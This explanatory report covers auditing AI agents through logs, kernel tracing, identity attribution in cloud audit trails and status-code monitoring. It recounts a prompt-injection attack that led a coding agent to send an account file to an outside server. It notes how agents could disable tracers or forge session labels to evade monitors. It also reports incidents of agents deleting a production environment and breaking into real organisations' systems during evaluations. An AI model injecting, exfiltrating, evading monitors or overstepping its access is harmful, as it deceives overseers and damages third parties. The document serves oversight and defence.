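A tracing program outside the harness can record actions that the harness never logged. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or make a connection, so a tracer there can record these actions without relying on the harness's logs.

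AgentSight records an agent's exchanges with its model and the programs, files and connections that follow. It copies the exchanges from the machine's encryption library, at the point where the text is readable, and collects the rest from the kernel. It links the two sets of data by checking which program started which, how close together events occurred (within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response), and whether the same text, such as a filename, appears in both. It then uses a second language model to assess whether the actions in the combined trace fit the task.

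In one test, the researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt led it to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole chain, from the web page to the transfer, in 521 events, which it merged into 37. The second model correctly identified the chain as an attack. This was a single staged attack, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the model raises false alarms, so the trace is better evidence than the model's judgement of it.

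AgentSight slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% across three tasks, with a range of 0.4% to 4.9%. Each task ran only three times with AgentSight and three times without it, and some differences were about a second, so variation in the model's response time could account for much of the measured slowdown. The true slowdown is probably small, but its exact size is uncertain.

Matching by time and family tree becomes harder when the agent leaves work to run later. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent writes a script to a file, and a scheduled job that the agent didn't start runs the script that night. CloudTrail would show deletions by the job's principal hours after the agent had finished. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by marking files as well as programs. It marks any program the agent starts, any file a marked program writes to, and any program that later reads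 a marked file. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of this kind that was missing from the harness's own trace. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

A mark means that the agent may have influenced a program, but marks can spread too far. When a marked program ends, Agent-Warden also marks the program that started it, even if no data passed between them. Agent-Warden ignores failed operations, so it would not show that an agent tried and failed to open a forbidden file. It covers only programs and ordinary files, so the auditor would still need CloudTrail to connect the script to the deleted disks.

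Both tools have to run on the machine where the agent works, so a customer can't use them on an agent that a vendor hosts. Cui and colleagues also assume that the agent has no control over the kernel. Many companies give agents full administrator rights on a virtual machine for convenience, and an agent with those rights could stop the tracer.

### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how much of a run the records contain. Both start from the relevant actions, meaning those that matter to the rules of the deployment. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions about which the records contain anything at all:

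action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

Record fidelity measures how well the records describe the actions they contain. For each recorded action, the auditor lists the fields needed to reconstruct its effect, then calculates the share of those fields that remain in the record. Record fidelity is the average of these shares.

Suppose the agent in the disk example handles five disks. For each one it reads the tag, asks for approval, takes a snapshot and deletes the disk, which makes 20 relevant actions. The records contain all of these except the five requests for approval, so the action coverage rate is 15/20 = 0.75.

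Suppose also that each of the 15 recorded actions needs six fields: the time, principal, operation, target, content and outcome. That makes 90 required fields. If the log omits the content of all 15 actions and the outcome of three, it contains 72 of the required fields, and record fidelity is 72/90 = 0.80.

Dividing the totals gives the right answer here only because every action needs the same number of fields. If one action keeps 5 of 10 required fields and another keeps 2 of 2, the shares are 0.5 and 1, which average to a fidelity of 0.75. Dividing the totals would give 7/12, or about 0.58.

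A team should report both coverage and fidelity. A log that contains only the name of each tool can have perfect coverage and a fidelity close to zero. Fidelity can also look high because it excludes actions with no log entry. In the disk example, counting the five missing actions as zero would reduce the average share of surviving fields from 0.80 to 0.60.

Neither measure accounts for which actions are missing. If the records lacked the five snapshots instead of the five approvals, coverage would still be 0.75, but the auditor could check the approval rule. Nian and colleagues leave thresholds to each deployment and give no evidence about which values are good enough.

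Calculating the coverage rate also requires the true number of relevant actions, which the log being audited can't provide. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent record contains three emails and an independent gateway shows four. Measured against the gateway, the record's coverage is 0.75, but the true figure is lower if the gateway also missed an email. A test run gives a more reliable figure when the tester knows every action in advance.

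### Cost, secrets and personal data

Price is a fairly weak reason not to log more API calls, though it is the usual one. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events delivered to storage, so logging a million file reads by an agent costs one dollar, plus storage. The bill grows when the log includes every program and person using the same data. In one of AWS's pricing examples, 300 million data events cost $300. Customers can reduce the cost by filtering events by operation, but a wrong filter creates new gaps in the log.

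Logging the text of an agent's work costs more per action. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) puts the typical price of loading logs into a cloud service at $0.10 to $0.50 per gigabyte, with CloudWatch at the upper end. Microsoft's sample entry for a model call has about 30,000 tokens of input, or very roughly 120 kilobytes of text. A million such calls would produce about 120 gigabytes and cost around $60 to log at the CloudWatch price, which most companies that can pay for that many calls can afford.

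The cost rises for agents that read large amounts of machine data. *Agent-Native Telemetry* puts the log output of a large company at tens to hundreds of terabytes a day, and taking in even ten terabytes would cost about $5,000 at the same price. If an agent's harness copies everything the agent reads, the company pays again for data it already has. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full content. An auditor can use a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the data, to check that the content hasn't changed. A hash can't restore deleted content, so the full copy has to last as long as the log that points to it.

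A more serious objection to logging more detail is that it can expose secrets and personal data. An agent record can contain passwords, customers' names and whole documents that the agent read. A tracer like AgentSight copies the same material from the encryption library. On Kubernetes, logging every request body would copy a password into the log whenever someone stored one through the API. Anyone who can read the logs can then read the secrets, often without access to the systems they came from.

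AWS advises removing personal data before the log is stored and says this is the only reliable point at which to do it. This protects people well, but the removed data can't be recovered. An auditor who later needs to know whether an agent emailed a customer's address to the wrong person can't find out from a log without addresses. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between privacy and auditing and list possible remedies, such as restricted access and selective recording, but don't establish which preserve enough detail for an audit.

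A sensible compromise is to remove passwords and keys everywhere, since an auditor almost never needs their values, and to keep other sensitive content for a limited time in a separate store that few people can open. The long-term log can then contain identifiers, times, outcomes and hashes. This would be enough for the disk example, where the auditor needs each disk's identifier and tag, the approver's identity, and the times of the approval and the deletion. Of these, only the approver's identity is personal data.

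## Tying a call to an agent and a person

A log entry records the principal behind a call, but any program with that principal's credential can make the call, so the entry may not show which agent acted or who started it. This problem is common with coding agents because developers choose which credentials their agents use. AWS notes that developers often give an agent their own administrator login, a shared development role or even a production role.

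### Three entries for one deletion

Suppose a developer named Dana asks an agent to clean up a test project, and the agent deletes the disk vol-EXAMPLE1. The invented extracts below show how the `userIdentity` part of the CloudTrail entry might look under three arrangements.

The agent uses Dana's own login:

```
"userIdentity": { "type": "IAMUser", "userName": "dana" }
```

The agent uses a role that several programs share:

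```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/disk-cleaner/cleanup-service"
}
```

The agent has a role of its own, and the entry also records the person it works for:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/cleanup-agent/run-42",
  "onBehalfOf": { "userId": "dana-EXAMPLE" }
}
```

The entry with Dana's login shows only that the caller had her credential. Dana may have typed the command herself, her agent may have sent it, or someone may have stolen the credential. The text that describes the calling program may differ between Dana's calls and her agent's, and so may the pace of the calls. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that an agent's action under a person's credential looks the same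 as that person's own action in every later log. AWS points out that an agent can make thousands of API calls in seconds, but a script that Dana wrote could do that too. The agent record on her laptop would be better evidence if it contains a tool result with the same request identifier as the CloudTrail entry.

The entry for the shared role doesn't identify a person. If three agents and a nightly script use disk-cleaner, any of the four could have deleted the disk. Teleport, which sells access-control software, describes the same gap in a common AWS setup where an agent on AgentCore calls a function on Lambda. CloudTrail shows the function's role but not the person who triggered the action. When an employee leaves, the tools she could use keep running for everyone else who uses that agent. Teleport sells a remedy for this, but the gap follows from sharing a role, so the reader doesn't have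 to rely on Teleport's account.

An auditor can conclude more from the entry with the agent's own role. It shows that the caller used the role cleanup-agent in a session labelled run-42, and that the session was connected to Dana's login. It doesn't show that Dana asked for this disk to be deleted, since she may have asked only for a list of unused disks. Establishing whether she approved the deletion requires separate evidence.

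In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, South (2025) calls the first arrangement impersonation and recommends replacing it with delegation. Under delegation, the agent proves that a person has authorized it while remaining identifiable as a separate party.

### Session names, tags and source identities

To use an AWS role, which has no password, a program calls the AssumeRole operation with the role, a session name and optional tags, such as AccessType with the value AI. AWS checks that the program may use the role and returns a temporary credential, which lasts an hour in AWS's example. The program signs its later calls with this credential, and CloudTrail records the role and session name in the `arn` for each call.

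The tags are harder to find. CloudTrail records them in the entry for AssumeRole, under `requestParameters.principalTags`, and the auditor has to use the session name to connect that entry to the later calls. This fails if many sessions have the same name. AWS's sample code for this purpose always uses the name "mcp-server-session", so a company that copied it unchanged would give every run on that server the same name. A harness developer can avoid this by putting the run's identifier in the session name. If sessions share a name, the auditor can often separate them by the identifier of the temporary access key.

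Session names and tags are reliable only if the program that calls AssumeRole sets them correctly. AWS tells customers who run their own MCP servers that they must trust that nobody has modified the server's code. An agent with a command line and permission to use the role could open its own session, name it "dana-manual" and leave out the AI tag. An administrator can restrict the names and tags that a role accepts, but an agent could still choose a permitted value that is misleading.

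AWS also offers a label called the source identity, which persists when a user or agent changes roles. Red Canary, a security company, demonstrated this with a user who assumed one role, used it to assume another, and then made an ordinary call. The log entry for that last call still contained the source identity, so an investigator could trace the call to the user without matching access keys. However, an agent that assumes the first role itself can set the source identity to any name unless something restricts the value.

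### Marks from AWS's agent tooling

AWS runs several MCP servers that let agents call AWS services. One of them, the AWS MCP Server, uses the developer's credentials, so the log still lists the developer's role as the principal. To distinguish the agent's calls from the developer's own, AWS adds two context keys, which are facts about a request that its permission system can check. According to AWS, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any call that comes through one of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name. AWS adds the keys after the request leaves the agent, so the agent can't forge them.

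In CloudTrail, the server's name appears in the `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent` fields. In AWS's sample entry, a role called DeveloperRole reads a stored file, and all three fields contain `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. An auditor can filter on this name to find the agent's calls. But in `sourceIPAddress` it replaces the developer's network address, which the auditor then has to look for elsewhere.

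The marks cover only one of an agent's routes to AWS. Coding agents such as Kiro (Amazon's own) and Claude Code can also run shell commands, and a command that deletes a file goes straight to AWS under the developer's existing credentials, with no mark. AWS acknowledges that a rule against deletions through its servers would not stop an agent from making the same deletion through the shell. The mark is therefore good evidence that a call went through the server, but an unmarked call can't be attributed to a person on that basis. Even with a mark, a model may not have chosen the action, because a person can write a program that sends requests to the server.

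Default log settings may also hide the marked calls. AWS classifies calls that its MCP servers pass on to other services as data events, which CloudTrail does not log by default. Taken literally, this means CloudTrail could omit a disk deletion sent through the server but log the same deletion sent from the command line. AWS's sample is a file read, which would be a data event anyway, so it doesn't show how deletions are logged. A company can check by making a test deletion through the server and looking for a log entry.

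AWS can also connect an agent's calls to a particular sign-in through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access without handing over a password. When Dana authorises her agent's software, AWS logs an AuthorizeOAuth2Access entry, and when it issues or renews the software's token, it logs a CreateOAuth2Token entry. Both entries contain an identifier for the software and one for the sign-in session. API calls made with the token have the same session identifier, so the auditor can trace a call back to the session in which Dana authorised the software.

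The software's identifier may be weaker evidence than the sign-in. South warns that some MCP servers let any program register for an identifier without proving what it is, which produces large numbers of anonymous clients. Such an identifier distinguishes one registration from another but doesn't establish whose software registered.

For an outside vendor's agents, the `invokedByDelegate` field may help. It contains the provider's AWS account number, according to AWS's *CloudTrail*, a page on temporary access for product providers. This identifies the company but not which of its agents or employees made the call.

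### What a caller can write for itself

The table lists the usual source of each mark in CloudTrail. An agent that controls the program named in the middle column can generally choose the mark's value.

| Mark | Who sets it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Role | AWS, from the credential | The caller had a credential for this role |
| Session name and tags | The program that assumes the role | That program chose this label |
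| Source identity | The program that assumes the first role | That program chose this label, and later roles kept it |
| `userAgent` on a direct call | The caller | The caller described itself in this way |
| MCP server's name in `invokedBy` | AWS | The call came through this server |
| `onBehalfOf` | AWS, from a sign-in | The session was connected to this person's login |
| `invokedByDelegate` | AWS | An outside provider acted from this account |

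A label that the caller can choose can still be useful. If a harness writes the run's identifier into every session name and the agent cannot change it, an auditor can easily find the calls from one run. The name is weak evidence about whether the agent evaded the harness, because an agent that had done so could have used any name.

The `onBehalfOf` field is the table's strongest link to a person. AWS's *CloudTrail use cases for IAM Identity Center* explains that the field's `userId` is unique to one person and never changes. To match the `userId` to a name, the auditor needs access to the directory in IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for managing staff logins.

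### Identities for agents

The simplest improvement is to give each agent its own principal. With a ready-made coding agent, a developer can usually choose the role in a settings file but can't make the agent add tags to its direct calls, so a separate role may be the only way to mark those calls. AWS recommends giving agent roles narrower permissions than the equivalent human roles and tagging each one with the key Usage and the value Agent. An administrator sets this tag on the role in advance, unlike a session tag. It shows that the company meant the role for agents, although a developer with access could still use it by hand.

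Microsoft and Google both offer identities made for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own identity in the customer's staff directory, and the agent can act either under its own authority or on behalf of a signed-in user. The Azure Activity Log records some details from the caller's token, which can include both a user and an application. Google Cloud can give an agent on its managed runtime a unique identity. For older setups in which one account acts through another, the `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` field in Google Cloud's audit entries lists the accounts behind the one that made the call.

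An identity is useful to an auditor only if the agent couldn't have claimed someone else's. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a method called attestation, in which the platform checks what program is running, where it is running and under which service account. The program can't choose any of these. The platform then issues a credential that expires within minutes, and the agent proves its identity when it opens the connection. If a gateway instead reads the caller's name from the text of the request, the agent in effect chooses its own identity. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that sells an attestation system, and they report private pilots without measured results, but the distinction between proven and stated identities doesn't depend on their product.

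An agent may also exist for only a single task, and by the time an auditor reads its name in a log, the company may have deleted the identity and any record of who owned it. The number of identities makes this worse. *Who Governs the Machine* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites a ratio of more than 80 machine identities to each human one in large organisations. A company therefore needs to keep a dated list of agent identities, with the owner and purpose of each, for as long as it keeps the logs.

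### Tokens that name a person and an agent

Some tokens carry both names. An internet standard from 2020, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), defines a field for this called `act`, short for "actor". Suppose Dana's agent needs to call a company's disk service:

1. Dana signs in, and the authorization server issues a token for her.
2. The agent sends that token to the authorization server, together with a token that proves its own identity.
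3. The server checks both and decides whether this agent may act for Dana.
4. The server issues a new signed token with Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor.
5. The agent sends the new token with its request, and the disk service checks the signature and can log both names.

The relevant part of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
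}
```

The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token has no `act` field and the agent appears as Dana. The service that receives the token can't detect that an agent was involved.

Because the authorization server signs the token, the agent can't change either name without breaking the signature. This makes the token much stronger evidence than a session tag. It shows that the server let the agent act for Dana, often in broad terms, but not that Dana chose the particular disk. The service that accepts the token also has to log both names, because an entry with only "dana" doesn't identify the agent.

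The names of the agent and the person often get lost when one system calls another. An agent may send its token to an MCP server, which then makes its own request to another service. South notes that the protocol had not fully standardised this second request, and that developers often wrote their own solutions. On AWS, the server would normally exchange the token for a temporary role credential, and the agent's name would appear in CloudTrail only if the server's developer had copied it into a session name, tag or source identity. The server's code would choose that value, so the name would no longer be backed by a signature.

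South considers OAuth adequate for agents that work inside one company while the user is present, but less suited to agents that cross company boundaries or continue for hours after the user has left. OAuth was designed for individual users, so it also has no good way to represent an agent that takes instructions from a whole team in a shared chat. Even a perfect token might name only the colleague who connected the agent, and the auditor would need the chat history to find out who asked for a deletion.

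### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose Dana gives the clean-up to a planning agent, which decides which disks are unused and passes the deletions to a cleanup agent. Dana's instruction is in the planning agent's record. The message between the agents should be in both agents' records, as a tool call in one and as an instruction in the other. The cleanup agent assumes its own role and deletes the disk, and CloudTrail records that role. An auditor who starts from the missing disk and reads only CloudTrail will find the cleanup agent, but not the planning agent or Dana.

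The omission can lead an auditor to blame the wrong agent. If the planning agent mistook a disk in use for an unused one, the cleanup agent only carried out a bad instruction. Nian and colleagues describe a similar handoff between two agents, in which the log also omits that the second agent selected a third-party skill during the run.

A source identity would partly repair the chain. If the harness set it to "dana" at the first role and the later role inherited it, the deletion entry would contain Dana's name and the cleanup agent's role, but the planning agent would still be missing. The `act` field can hold the whole chain, because one actor can sit inside another:

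```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor in the token is the one making the current call, and the inner one acted before it. This record is complete only if the agents obtain a new token at each handoff. If the planning agent instead shares its credential with the cleanup agent, the log will name the planning agent as the caller for both agents' actions. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that agents often pass instructions and credentials along chains whose links nobody has verified cryptographically, and they treat every handoff as a possible gap in accountability.

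### Attribution completeness

Nian and colleagues measure how often the records preserve a whole chain. For each relevant action, the chain runs from the party that carried it out back to the person or system that started the work. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover every link:

attribution completeness = relevant actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

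Suppose the planning agent deletes two disks itself and passes three to the cleanup agent. The chains for its own deletions have two links, the planning agent and Dana. Those for the other three have three links: the cleanup agent, the planning agent and Dana. The auditor recovers the following:

| Disk | True chain | What the records show | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning agent, Dana | Both | 2 of 2 |
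| 2 | Planning agent, Dana | Both | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | Cleanup agent, planning agent, Dana | All three | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | Cleanup agent, planning agent, Dana | Cleanup agent and Dana | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | Cleanup agent, planning agent, Dana | Cleanup agent only | 1 of 3 |

Three of the five chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 3/5 = 0.60. Nian and colleagues also define attribution chain depth as the average number of links recovered per chain, which here is (2 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.8. With perfect records, the depth would be 13/5 = 2.6.

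Disk 4 scores only one link because the measure counts back from the last agent and stops at the first gap. It gets the same score as disk 5, even though its records name Dana and disk 5's don't. An auditor who mainly needs to find the responsible person should therefore also report how many actions can be traced to a named person, which is four out of five here.

The formula also counts a name regardless of how it got into the log, so a company could reach 1.0 with session tags that its agents wrote themselves. A stricter auditor could calculate the figure twice, once with all marks and once with only those that the caller couldn't set. Some outcomes have no single chain, such as when two agents each supply half of the information behind a bad decision. For these, Nian and colleagues suggest recovering a network of influences, which is harder to score.

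Aegis records which agent made a tool call and in which session, but only part of the chain behind the call. Its creators list full-chain attribution among the field's open problems, particularly when the agents come from different developers and have no common log format.

### The Kiro outage

A dispute at Amazon shows how much identity records can settle. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that errors involving Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two AWS outages. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers had let the Kiro coding agent make certain changes in mid-December 2025, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used. The Stack reported that a senior employee had told the Financial Times that the engineers let the agent resolve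 an issue without intervention.

Amazon published a reply that attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event briefly interrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Amazon also told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Decoder, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that AI tools were involved by coincidence, and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting. The Decoder also reported that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and no peer review.

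The two sides also disagreed about a second outage. In its reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if a smaller internal incident did occur.

Amazon's reply contains no log entries, so outsiders can't check either account. Inside the company, CloudTrail or an equivalent internal log should show which role deleted the environment and when, and the role's settings at the time would show whether its permissions were too broad. That could confirm Amazon's statement about access, but it might not show whether Kiro or the engineer sent the deletion request. If Kiro used the engineer's role from a command line, the entries would resemble those for Dana's borrowed login. AWS had only launched its managed MCP servers in preview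 that month, so the marks they leave in logs may not have been available.

Kiro's own record would be more useful for determining whether the engineer approved the deletion. It should contain the proposed deletion and either the engineer's confirmation or a setting that let the agent proceed without one. A confirmation would support Amazon's emphasis on the user, and a run without one would support the employee's account.

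No identity record could show whether the cause was "user error" or "AI error", because the same deletion can be both. The role permitted it, and, if the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent chose it. Amazon argued that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. That is true of the permissions, but an engineer working by hand might not have deleted the environment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which would help with either kind of error.

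The label was still disputed in a later series of incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference to AI disappeared before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

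## Using status codes to notice trouble during a run

An auditor can trace a deleted disk to an agent and a person only after somebody notices that the disk is missing. A company with hundreds of agent runs a day can't have staff read every log entry as it arrives, so it usually counts calls by outcome and investigates when the counts change.

### From a count to the entries behind it

A log entry describes one call, while a monitoring metric is a number that software measures at regular intervals, such as the number of refused calls per minute. Metrics take little space to store and are easy to chart because they leave out nearly everything in the entries, including which disk each call concerned.

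Suppose the metric for the test project normally shows one or two refusals every ten minutes, and at 10:40 it shows 45. The increase could have several explanations, so the team opens the log and finds 45 refused deletions, all from the session run-42. If they all target the same disk, the harness is probably repeating a call that can't succeed. If they target 45 different disks, the agent is trying one disk after another that its role doesn't allow it to delete, and the team should stop the run while it finds out why.

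Google Cloud provides a count of this kind for all of its APIs. According to *Monitoring API usage*, Google Cloud samples the number of completed requests every 60 seconds and labels them with both the HTTP code and the gRPC code. A team can therefore chart refusals as 403 even though the audit log stores them as 7. The console also breaks errors down by operation, so the team knows which operation, code and period to look for in the audit log. If the refused calls were reads, the audit log may not contain them, because Google Cloud doesn't log most reads by default.

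The status code count can take up to 30 minutes to appear after each sample, and a short run may finish before then. The agent's harness receives each tool result immediately, so its developer can make it pause after, say, ten refused calls. Google Cloud recommends monitoring the successes and failures of an agent's tool calls as well as its API calls. But a tool call that runs a script may make a hundred API calls and return only "done", even if some of them failed.

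Google Cloud advises customers to raise an alert on a sustained change from the norm, not on the first server error. It also warns that metrics are of little use for a service the customer calls only occasionally. This is a problem for single runs. If an agent makes 40 calls and two fail, its error rate is 5%, but one missing permission and one retry could cause that.

### Error rates in CloudTrail

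CloudTrail Insights, the optional AWS feature that flags unusual activity, automates the comparison with the norm. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail Insights* (2025) describes two measures. The call rate is the number of calls per minute to an operation, counting only writes for management events. The error rate is the number of calls per minute that return an error, which can include reads.

Insights compares each rate with its average over roughly the previous seven days. When a rate differs far enough from that average, Insights writes one event when the unusual activity starts and another when it ends. AWS's *Viewing Insights events for trails with the console* gives the example of an operation that normally returns one AccessDenied error per minute and starts returning three. AWS displays this as a rate change of 300%, although the increase is 200%.

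An unusual rate can involve very few calls. The sample in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails* concerns an operation AWS uses when groups of machines grow or shrink. The baseline is 0.0000882 calls per minute over 11,336 minutes, or one call in nearly eight days. The unusual rate is 0.6 calls per minute for five minutes, or three calls. None returned an error, and all came through AWS's own tool for deploying software. Insights correctly flagged the activity as unusual, but the sample contains no sign of harm.

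To find the cause, the team opens a tab that lists the log entries for the same operation, from one minute before the unusual activity to one minute after it. The team can also remove the filter to see every call from that period, which is useful if the agent tried something else after a refusal. Another tab lists the principals and calling programs that contributed most to the change, up to five of each. If several agents share a role, the list shows only the role.

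Insights calculates a baseline for each account and region, not for each agent, as AWS explained when it launched the feature. In an account where a broken script causes a thousand refusals a day, ten more from an agent won't stand out. If an agent causes refusals at a steady rate for a week, those refusals also become part of the baseline. AWS said that Insights events usually arrive within 30 minutes, so, like Google Cloud's count, they may come too late to interrupt a short run.

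### Patterns of failed calls

Failed calls are weak evidence of wrongdoing. When AWS added error rates to Insights, it suggested that customers might respond to a spike by updating permissions or raising resource limits, which are remedies for ordinary faults (AWS, 2021). Elastic, which sells log-search software, has published a rule that looks for rare AWS error codes. Elastic warns that such errors can be by-products of attempts to explore an account or gain more privileges, but rates the alert as low severity.

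Repeated refusals may mean that an agent is testing the limits of its permissions, or that it lacks a permission its task requires. In the log, a missing permission tends to appear as the same operation refused repeatedly, whereas an agent testing its limits will probably try different operations or targets. Google Cloud notes that if every call under one credential fails while other credentials work, the problem is probably with the account itself.

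A refusal followed by a success under another principal deserves more attention. Suppose AWS refuses disk-cleaner's request to delete vol-EXAMPLE1, then accepts the same request from an administrator role three minutes later. The agent may have used a credential that nobody meant it to have, or Dana may have seen the refusal, agreed that the disk should go and deleted it herself. The team can't find this pattern by counting errors and successes, because the pattern adds only one of each to the totals. They have to search the entries for refused changes and check whether a later call made the same change to the same target. If one did, the agent record may show whether the agent sent it.

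When an agent causes a burst of "not found" errors, it may be guessing at names or using identifiers it made up. It may also be working in the wrong region, or from an old list that includes disks a colleague has since deleted. If the log shows earlier deletions of those disks, that supports the old list as the explanation. Some programs also check that a name is free before creating a resource, and "not found" is then the desired result.

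An agent stuck in a loop or copying data in bulk can trigger rate limiting, which produces the code 429. So can several programs that are working normally but share a quota on a busy day. Google Cloud reports rate quota use for each operation, such as `disks.list`, within about five minutes. A team may therefore notice a looping agent from its quota use well before the count of 429s appears. The quota figures cover a whole project, so the team still needs the log entries or the agent record to identify the agent.

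### Harmful calls that succeed

If the agent in the disk example deletes a disk without approval, the call succeeds and the error count stays at zero. An agent with an administrator's login would be refused less often, although it could do much more damage. A drop in the error rate after someone widens a role's permissions doesn't mean the agent has become safer.

Counting successful calls can help detect large-scale harm. AWS (2025) extended Insights to data events and says it can detect, for example, a surge in deletions of stored files. But an agent that deletes four correct disks and one wrong one doesn't cause a surge. To catch that error, the company needs a rule that checks the content of each call, such as an alert when an agent deletes a disk that isn't on a list of disks approved for deletion. That works only if people record their approvals in a form a program can read.

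### How two institutions found out in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running seven models through a cybersecurity exercise. The models had internet access, and their developers' misuse filters were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its network monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

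The hour is the time from the alert to containment. The agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed. The signal came from the network record, but staff needed the agents' own records to understand it. They then scanned the records of all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. AISI says that its monitoring was general and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged the behaviour sooner.

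Anthropic had no alert, but decided to check its past cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. That day the reviewers found transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests. The next day they identified three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

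The earliest incidents dated from April, at least twelve weeks before Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The evidence was in the agent records the whole time. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything themselves. OpenAI reports that it also learned of one incident from an outside company, Irregular, which runs evaluations for it and notified it on 29 July.

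Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the transcripts had gone unread. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. The paper doesn't give the sample size. If Anthropic reviewed a random 10% of transcripts, there was a 10% chance that the sample included an incident confined to one run, and about a 34% chance that it included at least one run from the incident that took four. Anthropic has since added a program that checks actions during a test. If a model probes the limits of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

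Even a full review of transcripts can miss an incident if the reviewer relies on the model's reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, cite Anthropic's finding that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged one of Anthropic's own incidents. The model had wrongly reasoned that its actions were acceptable, and the monitor would have accepted that reasoning as a justification. Network traffic and status codes don't depend on the model's reasoning, which is a good reason to monitor them too. However, neither AISI nor Anthropic reports that a count of status codes gave the first sign of an incident.

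### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 5 of a company's 1,000 agent runs are troublesome. A rule that flags runs with an unusual number of refusals catches 80% of the troublesome runs and also flags 2% of the rest. It therefore catches 4 troublesome runs and misses 1, but it also flags about 20 of the 995 harmless runs, so most of the runs it flags are harmless.

share of alarms that are right = 4 ÷ (4 + 20) = 1/6

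The team will find nothing wrong in about five out of six alarms. Catching every troublesome run would barely help, because only 5 of 25 alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the rule flagged 0.4% of harmless runs instead of 2%, there would be about 4 false alarms, and half of all alarms would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how common trouble is. The table applies the same invented rule to the run counts that AISI and Anthropic reported.

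| Runs | Troublesome runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the example) | 5 | 4 | About 20 | About 1 in 6 |
| 122 (AISI) | 10 | 8 | About 2 | About 4 in 5 |
| 141,006 (Anthropic) | 6 | About 5 | About 2,820 | About 1 in 590 |

Both institutions were testing agents they had told to attack something, so neither rate is a good estimate for agents that clean up disks. Anthropic also counted only the six runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, so a company that wanted to catch lesser problems would have more runs to find.

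If checking the entries behind an alarm takes ten minutes, the 24 alarms in the example take four hours, which is reasonable for finding four troublesome runs. The alarms in the last row would take about 470 hours. A company with that many runs could require a second sign of trouble, such as unusual outbound traffic, before asking a person to look. Suppose the second rule is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. In the example, requiring both alarms would correctly flag about 3 runs and falsely flag fewer than one, but it would miss nearly 2 of the 5 troublesome runs. Two rules that both count errors would do worse, because a single expired credential could set off both.

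False alarms also affect how people treat real ones. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check the environments in which it trains its models, and found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

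## Reconstructing a run from its logs

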